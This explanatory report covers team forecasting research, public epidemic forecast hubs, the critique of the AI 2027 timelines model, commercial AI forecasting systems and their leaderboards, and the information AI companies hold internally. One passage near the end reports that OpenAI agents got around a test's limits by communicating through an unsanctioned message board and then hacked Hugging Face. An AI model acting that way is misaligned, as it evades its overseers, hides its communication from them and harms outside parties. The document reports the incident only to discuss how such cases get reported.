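|---|---|---|---|
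| First week | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.160 |
| Last week | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.108 |

Seeing the crowd's numbers improved individuals' scores by about 0.01 throughout. Talking added only a further 0.007 in the first week, but about 0.025 in the middle and last weeks. In the second season, the teams' lead over individuals also grew, from 0.025 in the first week to 0.045 in the last.

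A likely reason is that news accumulates while a question is open, and a team needs only one member to notice it. People working alone often fail to revisit their forecasts. When the project's forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating.

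Hiding forecasts is most useful at the start of a question, because early errors have the longest time to spread. Individual forecasters lose a little accuracy, but the organiser gets independent forecasts to average. Hiding forecasts permanently would be a mistake on long questions, where old forecasts go stale. Dropping stale forecasts improved Dana and colleagues' aggregate more than any other single change.

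This suggests that Ana and Ben would do best to write down their own forecasts first, then exchange sources, revise, and keep passing on news until the question closes. The organiser would have two independent forecasts from before the exchange, and could see from the sources how much of the evidence behind them overlaps.

It is less clear whether they should also exchange arguments in the first week. An early argument could spread a mistake just as an early number does, and none of these experiments varied when people first saw each other's reasons. Researchers could look for this kind of herding in the ordinary teams where one member wrote most of the comments, since those teams saw many reasons but mostly from one person.

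## How does open forecasting work, and who pays for it?

Members of the best teams in the Good Judgment Project explained their forecasts to each other, but they were still competing with other teams. Open forecasters publish their forecasts for everyone, including rivals. In one long-running example from public health, dozens of groups forecast the same epidemic every week, and a government agency uses the result.

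### How a forecast hub works

In the early 2010s, many research groups had models of influenza in the United States, but the models were little help during an epidemic. In a talk summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Rebecca Borchering of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explained that most groups published their results months or years late, and that the groups predicted different things and scored themselves in different ways. In 2013 the CDC responded with FluSight, a challenge in which every team forecasts the same quantities during the flu season. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started a similar project, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

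A hub is a shared, usually public store of forecasts in a strict format. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that nearly two dozen hubs now use. The organiser writes a file listing what to forecast, for which places and how far ahead. In each round, often weekly, every team uploads a table of forecasts, and a program checks its format. The organiser then combines the tables into an ensemble, an aggregate of models instead of people. When the true figures arrive, anyone can score every team.

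The COVID-19 hub accepted any team that used the right format. A full forecast of one state's deaths in one week consisted of 23 possible death totals. The team gave deaths a 1% chance of staying below the lowest total and a 99% chance of staying below the highest. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Each submission had a public timestamp, so nobody could secretly improve a forecast afterwards. Teams also had to supply a licence and a short description of their method, but the hub stored no code. Some teams publish more elsewhere. One FluSight team explained its method in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, where rivals are free to copy it.

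### How the combined forecasts did

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 18 months of forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. Their baseline model predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's. Of the 26 models that teams submitted, 17 beat it. The ensemble, which for most of the period was the median of all the submissions, had 39% less error than the baseline, and the best single model had 37% less.

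The ensemble's main advantage was reliability. It produced the best forecast less often than any other model, as one would expect of a median, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory. A health department that didn't know which model would do well that month had good reason to use the ensemble.

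The results for influenza are less favorable. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the FluSight ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. Only one model, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat it in both seasons.

An organiser might do better by giving more weight to teams that have recently been accurate. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six ways of doing this on three flu seasons. A mean weighted by each team's last two weeks cut the error of the national forecast by 20% in 2024–25 but more than doubled it in 2022–23. At least one weighted version beat the plain median each season, but none did so in all three, so they suggest keeping the median for now.

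The COVID-19 ensemble was weakest when the epidemic changed direction. It forecast too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Shared evidence may be part of the reason, since 24 of the 26 submitted models used reported case numbers. If Ana and Ben both read the same report, any errors in it also affect the median of their forecasts.

Because teams shared their forecasts and only outlined their methods, the hub could show which models did well but not why. Four of the seven best individual models used data beyond the standard counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but so did many worse ones. Testing whether the extra data helped would require running the same model with and without it, and the hub didn't collect such experiments.

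### What outsiders can check in open forecasts of AI

A flu forecast can be scored within weeks, but a forecast of when AI will be able to replace programmers may not be scored for years. It therefore matters more that outsiders can check the reasoning behind it. Three organisations publish much of the material that people use for such forecasts.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours. It then estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR has published the results of individual attempts and its analysis code, so outsiders can refit the trend or try a different curve. They can't repeat the whole test, because METR keeps most of the longer tasks private to prevent models from training on them.

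Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes free databases of AI models, the computing power used to train them, and their test scores. Anyone can download the data and recalculate a trend or dispute an entry. AI companies often don't say how much computing power they used, and in those cases outsiders can't check Epoch's estimate against the real figure.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published a complete forecasting model in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress. The model estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete until the tasks are long enough for a superhuman coder. Outsiders could run the code with their own assumptions. One of them describes in *The practical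 value of flawed models* setting the probability that the trend would keep accelerating to about zero, because the assumption of continued acceleration looked suspicious.

### A forecast that changed

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the forecasters, who had offered to pay for criticism, gave $500 each to titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson. It also reports that fixing the problems the two critics found, along with a few the forecasters noticed themselves, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version based on METR's trend. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

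Nine months of that shift came from one bug in the code that estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. titotal had found that the model gave implausible results for past years, and the bug was the main cause. Once the forecasters fixed it, the accelerating version of the model fitted METR's past data much better and the steady version fitted it worse. They admitted that the good fit was luck, because they hadn't tested the model on past data before publishing it.

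The two sides still disagree about acceleration. titotal showed that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different dates. The forecasters accept this, but they argue that progress must accelerate at some point, because an AI that can do everything people can do can handle tasks of any length, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They originally gave acceleration a 45% chance and now think that was too low. titotal also objects to basing life decisions on a model with so little support. They reply that people have to make decisions anyway, such as whether to start law school, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

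Better code made the model follow its own assumptions more closely, but did not necessarily make it more accurate. Still, nobody could have found the bug if the forecasters had published only the date "August 2027". The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for showing the forecasters his draft and sharing the code behind his graphs, which let others check his criticism too.

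### Are the reasons worth more than the number?

Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that a forecaster's facts, reasons and models are often more valuable than the final probability. A reader who disagrees with a model can change one number in it and see how the answer moves, but can only accept or ignore a bare 30%. He blames tournaments for part of the problem, because forecasters who have 30 or more questions to answer can't spend long on any of them. At public events he hosted, some top forecasters told him that they had spent more time preparing to talk about one question than they typically spent on a tournament question with large prizes.

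Schwarz's company sells forecasts that come with reasons and models, so he benefits if customers agree with him. The AI Futures Project's correction supports his view, and the COVID-19 hub is a partial counterexample. The CDC was able to use the hub's numbers in its public communications without seeing any team's code because it soon had scores for thousands of earlier forecasts. In December 2021, after the scores showed that forecasts of case numbers were unreliable, the CDC stopped publicising them. Readers of a forecast about a single event years away have no such record, so they need the reasons.

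### Early sharing and effort

If forecasters publish their methods while work is under way, others can improve on them but may also put in less work of their own. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, measured this trade-off in a two-week programming contest. They randomly divided 733 people from a contest website into three groups with similar skills. Everyone had to write a fast and accurate program for labelling genetic sequences.

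In one group, entrants saw each other's scores but no code until the contest ended. In another, everyone could see each program as soon as its writer submitted it. The third group switched from the first arrangement to the second after a week. Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. In the group that shared from the start, half went to the best programs and half to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

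| | Shared at the end | Shared after a week | Shared immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Immediate sharing discouraged people from taking part. Only 14% of that group submitted anything, compared with 19% of the group that shared at the end, and those who did submit reported working 10.0 hours instead of 14.1. They copied a lot, with 30 of the 33 looking at other people's programs, about 34 each on average. They also tried fewer approaches and concentrated on the ones already scoring well, but the group still produced the best program.

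Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, so chance could explain some of the difference, although the mixed group fell in between on nearly every measure. They warn against concluding that early sharing generally gives better results, and consider the trade-off the more general finding. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, concludes that early sharing is more useful when people already know a solution that works, and late sharing when they don't and need to try many ideas.

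Early sharing is less attractive in forecasting than it was in this contest, for two reasons. The programmers got a score immediately, so they knew which code was worth copying, but a forecaster may wait months to learn whether a method works. The contest also needed only one excellent program, whereas a hub combines many forecasts, and if the teams all adopt the same method, their errors will no longer cancel. Hubs avoid some of this by sharing the forecasts every week and leaving the code to the teams.

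### Who pays

Once Ana publishes her signal, anyone can use it without paying her. Suppose it costs her $1,000 to find and is worth $5 to each of 1,000 readers. The readers would gain $5,000 in total, but each would rather somebody else paid. Traders can also bet on her published forecast and keep the profit. The public isn't harmed, because it gets the forecast either way, but Ana may not recover her costs, so open forecasting needs a funder who doesn't mind free riders.

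The US government is the main funder of the epidemic hubs. Three researchers on the FluSight ensemble study had support from the National Institutes of Health and the CDC. According to CDC's *Insight Net* page, the agency has awarded more than $148 million to a network of outbreak-modelling partners, though this money also pays for training and many tools other than forecasts.

Money from one government depends on politics. CDC's *FY 2027 CJ Detail Table* shows a request to cut the agency's programme budget by about 18%, from $6.71 billion in 2026 to $5.48 billion in 2027. It is unclear from the table what would happen to forecasting, and in May 2026 the CDC was still inviting applications to run a network of influenza modelling centres, according to Govly's *CDC Funding Opportunity for Influenza Modeling and Forecasting Research Network* (2026), a listing of government contracts and grants.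 The hubs also rely on the government for data. Hospitals no longer had to report flu admissions after 1 May 2024, and Frutos and colleagues did not score forecasts for later weeks of that season.

Open forecasting outside public health has relied heavily on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had a fund for forecasting. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding the fund down, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting. It had already stopped taking applications and expected to support fewer projects than planned. Other parts of the organisation could still pay for forecasting projects, but these would compete with everything else those parts support.

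When open forecasting loses a funder, the work already published remains, and this is its best protection. The hub software is free to use and adapt. Kerr and colleagues list users including the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, a forecasting consortium in Australia and New Zealand, and California's health department. If the CDC stopped running hubs, another agency could copy the system, but someone would still have to pay the forecasters.

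### Being wrong for free

Open forecasters are usually paid even when they are wrong, whereas traders lose money. At the hubs, the penalty for error is public exposure, since Cramer and colleagues list every model's score under its team's name. One model's error was more than three times the baseline's, but it did the ensemble little harm because the ensemble takes the median, which one extreme forecast among forty barely moves.

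Public scoring works less well for forecasts about distant events. Someone who predicts superhuman coders in 2029 can collect praise, donations and speaking invitations for years before anyone can check the prediction. The AI Futures Project's partial answer is that a detailed model also makes predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how fast METR's time horizons grow. Critics can compare those predictions with events if the forecasters say in advance which results would change their minds.

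Reputation can also make people slow to change their minds. A group that becomes famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* has something to lose by moving the date. Soon after the critique appeared, Eli Lifland, one of the model's main developers, wrote that it wouldn't significantly move the group's overall median, then added an edit that it plausibly would. Zvi notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had by then moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. titotal also has a reputation to protect, as a sceptic. Readers can't remove either side's bias, but they can put their own assumptions into a public model, which they couldn't do with a pundit's opinion.

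### Leaving to trade or sell

Open forecasters may also find that their knowledge is worth far more in private. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems with the aim of automating work. Epoch's databases stayed public, but the three took with them the judgement they had built up by studying AI trends, which can't be published in a database. Donors who had funded the research because they worried about AI had unintentionally helped train the founders of a company that aims to speed up AI.

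A nonprofit that pays modest salaries may attract better researchers if the job leads to a well-paid one, and a ban on leaving would probably put good candidates off. The worse problem arises before researchers leave. A researcher who hopes to start a company next year has a reason to keep the most valuable findings out of this year's publications, and outsiders would struggle to notice what was missing. Funders could reduce this risk by requiring staff to declare their investments and business plans, and to publish their findings before trading on them.

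Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined publishing with trading. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays forecasting very rapid AI progress, online for free while he was setting up an investment firm of the same name. Unlike someone selling a secret, he could show investors his whole argument, because they were paying him to invest based on it. Publishing probably did little harm to his trading, since few readers believed the forecast strongly enough to move share prices at once. US law makes large investment managers report most of their holdings of US-listed shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so readers who wonder what he stands to gain can see roughly what his firm bought, though not why.

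## What is disclosed when AI systems forecast for profit?

Companies that sell AI forecasts have to convince customers that their systems work, but most would rather not explain how. A good score in a public contest can help convince customers while the method stays private.

### How good the systems are

On questions that resolve within about a year, the best AI systems now forecast roughly as well as the best people. Some of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters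 on the market questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the AI systems, but in the Good Judgment Project's experiments teams beat people working alone. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

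In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The professionals' combined forecast beat that of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question. On a yes/no question, that is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 70% and giving it 71%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, like the difference between 70% and 57%. In the summer 2026 contest it was 0.26 points (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

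The best individual professionals are still ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring contest, and four of the ten did in the summer. But Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, reports that the London company Mantic finished ahead of all 676 participants in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup and raised $25 million. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. In the spring contest, Mantic's bot had scored below all ten professionals.

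### How a forecasting system works

Most of the leading systems follow similar steps. Mantic describes its own in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. If the question is whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, search agents look for information such as news of a military buildup in the Caribbean and statements by President Trump. The system then condenses their findings into a prompt for a second model, which makes the forecast.

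Mantic's second model lists scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each one. Its forecast is the weighted average, across scenarios, of the chance that the event happens before the deadline. For example, if a scenario weighted 30% implies an 80% chance and another weighted 70% implies a 10% chance, the forecast is 31%.

Developers usually run several models, or one model several times, and combine the answers. Many then apply a correction called Platt scaling, which turns a probability *p* into *p*′ using

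ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

They estimate *a* and *b* from past questions. If *b* is zero, this is the same as extremizing with an exponent of *a*. The correction helps because AI models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. When Metaculus tried it on bots' forecasts from two seasons, it improved their Brier score on yes/no questions by 0.016.

### What the makers publish

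The table compares public descriptions of five systems.

| System | Search | Models | Combination and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torchcast | Gathers relevant evidence | Its own models and commercial ones | Produces a final probability |
| Cassi | Writes sub-questions and search queries, then filters results for relevance and date | Several | Another model reads the reasoning and makes the final forecast |
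| Mantic | Search agents, whose findings it summarises | An open model with extra training, and three named commercial models | A weighted average with published weights |
| Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* | Repeated searches, each guided by the last | Several forecasting agents | A supervisor agent settles disagreements, then Platt scaling |
| nostreambot | Two named services, with public code | Several leading models, with public code | The median, with public code |

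In July 2026, three entries from Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. The company told the Forecasting Research Institute that it used a "proprietary multi-agent architecture", and its outline of the steps would fit almost any forecasting system. The outline would not help a rival, or a customer who wanted to know when the system was likely to fail.

Mantic disclosed much more, though mainly about one part of its system. It trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date, with the Brier score as the reward. On questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. (On this scale, always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.) In the best combination of models Mantic found, this model had 40% of the weight, and Gemini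 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had 20% each.

When Mantic trained the same model without its search results and forecasting tools, the model gained only 3 points instead of 7. The research stage therefore matters a great deal, but the post describes it only briefly and doesn't list the agents' sources or prompts. The trained model was also an experiment that Mantic hadn't used in its tournaments up to then, so rivals couldn't learn from the post how to copy the bot that was beating them.

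Bridgewater's lab published a report that explains the main components of its forecasting system and tests some of them separately, even though a hedge fund might seem to have more reason than most to keep quiet. Without search, for example, the system's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times as bad. But the system still trailed the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets, according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, so the report probably gave away little that the fund could have traded on.

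Jan Flatley-Feldman, who made Nostreambot, the open-source bot that came eleventh in the spring 2026 contest, published its code and an account of what went wrong. The mistakes included an error in units that lost 80 points on one question and ten missed questions that lost about 150 points. Metaculus also publishes the code and prompts of the bots it runs. People who want to train their own model can follow the recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, which comes with a fixed public dataset.

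### Which methods work

Much of what outsiders know about good methods comes from Metaculus's surveys of bot makers. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* covered 39 developers from the autumn 2025 contest, 29 of them prize winners. Nearly all used a leading AI model, so the differences between bots came mostly from what their makers had built around the model. The five best bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points a question. Winners called AI models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others, and used more sources of information.

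Based on its spring 2026 survey of 48 competing bots, Metaculus advises developers to work more on research features than on reasoning features. One bot maker estimates in *One Shot Is Not Enough* that over 80% of the work went into how the agent finds and processes information. No single search service gave a consistent advantage over three seasons, though bots that used several did better. Having copies of a model argue with each other under different personalities does not seem to help. Several respondents told Metaculus that extra roles and clever structures made their bots worse.

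Most of these findings are correlations in small samples, and few developers can run controlled tests. A developer with a valuable trick could also answer the survey truthfully without mentioning it. But the hours developers worked were almost unrelated to their scores, and some bots in the top ten took under 40 hours to build. That would be surprising if success depended on secrets that take months to discover.

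### What a leaderboard shows

Companies also test their systems privately on questions that have already resolved, but an AI model may have seen the answers in training, or its search may find articles published after the event. Metaculus therefore distrusts claims of superforecaster accuracy based on such tests. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that the company did most of its development on resolved questions but treats live contests as the decisive test.

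A live score can still mislead, because forecasters can do well by copying the market. For each market question on ForecastBench, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that anyone who submitted that price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying.

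Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the price the forecasters saw. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

Dominus could do this because ForecastBench publishes the individual forecasts as well as the scores. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts on market questions were within half a percentage point of the market price. The system may have copied the price or reached the same conclusion independently. Outsiders can't tell which, because entrants don't publish what they put in their prompts.

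An AI system's written reasons can show whether its accuracy comes from its own forecasting skill or from following the market. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to its explanation for one of the meetings, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Without that explanation, its score would have looked like evidence of skill at forecasting interest rates.

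Customers' own questions don't appear on any leaderboard, and they may be quite different from the ones that do. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost him $8, and gave a probability of 7% with reasons and 212 sources. He learned far more than the public would have learned from a contest, but nobody can score the answer until 2040, and the systems earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner.

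A company can also enter several versions and advertise whichever does best. Preseen, another forecasting company, had two bots in the spring contest, which came second and fifth. By July, the fifth-place bot was about fortieth in the Metaculus Cup. ForecastBench lets teams enter anonymously, so a company could also drop an entry that did badly without being linked to it.

### Claims of trading profits

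One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both, but these are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences.

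The Kalshi claim, if accurate, would be hard to explain by luck. When prices are right, a bet leaves a trader's expected balance unchanged, or lower after fees. So a trader who had no edge and added no money could turn $35 into $2 million at most about once in 57,000 attempts, whatever the betting strategy. The stock market claim is weaker evidence, since one company among many can easily have a good year by luck.

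A system can earn profits on this scale by finding small pricing mistakes cheaply, even if it doesn't forecast much better than people. Suppose Ana's system finds contracts that are each underpriced by 4 cents. If a forecast costs $8, she covers the cost by buying 200 contracts. If Ben spends four hours on the same question and values his time at $50 an hour, he has to buy 5,000, and in a small market he would move the price long before that.

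A good contest score doesn't guarantee a profit either. A system that always agreed with the market price would do well on ForecastBench and earn nothing by trading. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch chief executive Dan Schwarz also distinguishes forecasting skill from trading profit. To support a claim like the one about Kalshi, a company could let an outside accountant check its trading account, which would reveal very little about its method.

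### Who gets the good forecasts?

The founder with the Kalshi profits doesn't expect to repeat them. He told Alexander that his AI had already taken the easy profits and that people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. One would expect this if cheap AI forecasts reduce everyone's advantage, including that of the people who build the AIs.

Good forecasts are getting cheaper for ordinary users. FutureSearch advertises forecasts at 5 to 11 cents a question, with a free trial. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Lightning Rod (2026) sells a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics chip. Open forecasting also becomes easier to pay for. For example, two readers who each value a forecast at $5 can split the cost of an $8 forecast.

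Forecasting methods also lose their advantage quickly even when they are kept secret. Metaculus estimates that the leading AI models gain about 0.9 points a month on its scale, so a well-built system's lead of 5 to 11 points equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. Published stock market predictors lost their advantage much more slowly.

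But the companies can apply their methods to each new model, so they may stay six months ahead indefinitely. Private work also seems to add more than it used to. A plain bot that Metaculus built around a single model came first in early 2025, and at least one Metaculus bot reached the top ten in every contest before spring 2026, when none did. Contests also can't show how good a system is if its owner never enters it. The only evidence on AI companies' private use of forecasting is a guess by a reviewer with minimal inside information, which Alexander passes on in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. The reviewer suggested that these companies already base strategic decisions on advice from unreleased models.

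This evidence suggests that most people will be able to buy forecasts nearly as good as the best, but won't see the forecasts others have bought. In an active market, trading on a private forecast moves the price, which reveals information about the forecast. Alexander's question about respiratory infections had no such market, and the public knows the answer only because he wrote about it. Lightning Rod's customers can run its model on their own systems, so even the company may not see their questions.

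Readers also can't easily tell how much weight to give AI forecasts that agree. Alexander also asked Preseen's system his question, and it gave 8.8%, close to FutureSearch's 7%. As with Ana's and Ben's matching forecasts, the agreement counts for much less if both systems relied on the same model and the same articles. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make such similar predictions that combining them helps little. To judge whether the second forecast was worth buying, a reader would need both companies to name their models and sources.

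## What do AI companies know that outside forecasters do not?

People who forecast AI progress mostly rely on released models, public benchmarks and company announcements. The companies that build the leading models know much more, because they test models before releasing them, measure how much those models speed up their own research, and learn of accidents that outsiders may never notice.

### What stays inside

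AI companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Outsiders who test the newest public model are therefore often testing an older model than the one the company is using to build its next.

Access to unreleased models can change a forecast. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

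Companies also know how much AI helps their researchers. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. When METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, it estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Secrecy doesn't explain all of that difference, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have believed what the companies were telling them.

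Safety incidents are harder for outsiders to find out about. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the British government what reporting requirements covered such incidents. Hugging Face, as the victim, was also in a position to report this one. When an agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's systems, the developer's staff may be the only people who know.

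### How some of it gets out

The simplest way for a company to share what it knows is to publish a figure and let outsiders work out what it implies. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If code is easier to produce and staff use it to test more ideas, but find good ones no more often, the amount of code can rise eightfold while research speeds up much less.

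Companies also publish risk reports, but the evidence behind them may stay private. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. One weakness was a staff survey whose size and framing made it poor evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

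An outside evaluator can look at such evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read private evidence for a report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies that build them. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Such arrangements are voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

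Selling shares to the public can also bring information out, because US law requires a company to tell investors about material risks and punishes it for misleading them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing in early November 2026 that it might imminently meet this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, so investors and forecasters learned this on the same day.

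### OpenAI publishes a record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies usually keep such measurements private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the quality of these predictions to compare models and agree on safety standards.

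The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A model reads text it has not seen in training and gives a probability to each possible next fragment. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. This is the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, with the sign reversed, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right fragment.

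OpenAI gave loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Within two days, Cotra and Denain (2026) had fitted two straight lines to them for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

An outsider can use this in a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, or about five months at the new one. The five-month estimate could easily be wrong because the new rate comes from less than a year of data, but nobody outside OpenAI could have calculated either estimate a week earlier. Some had doubted that pretraining was still improving at all. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training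 is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as rare transparency from a closed company.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several weaknesses of the measure. The measure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Scores also depend on how a model splits text into fragments, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Even a correct forecast of the loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

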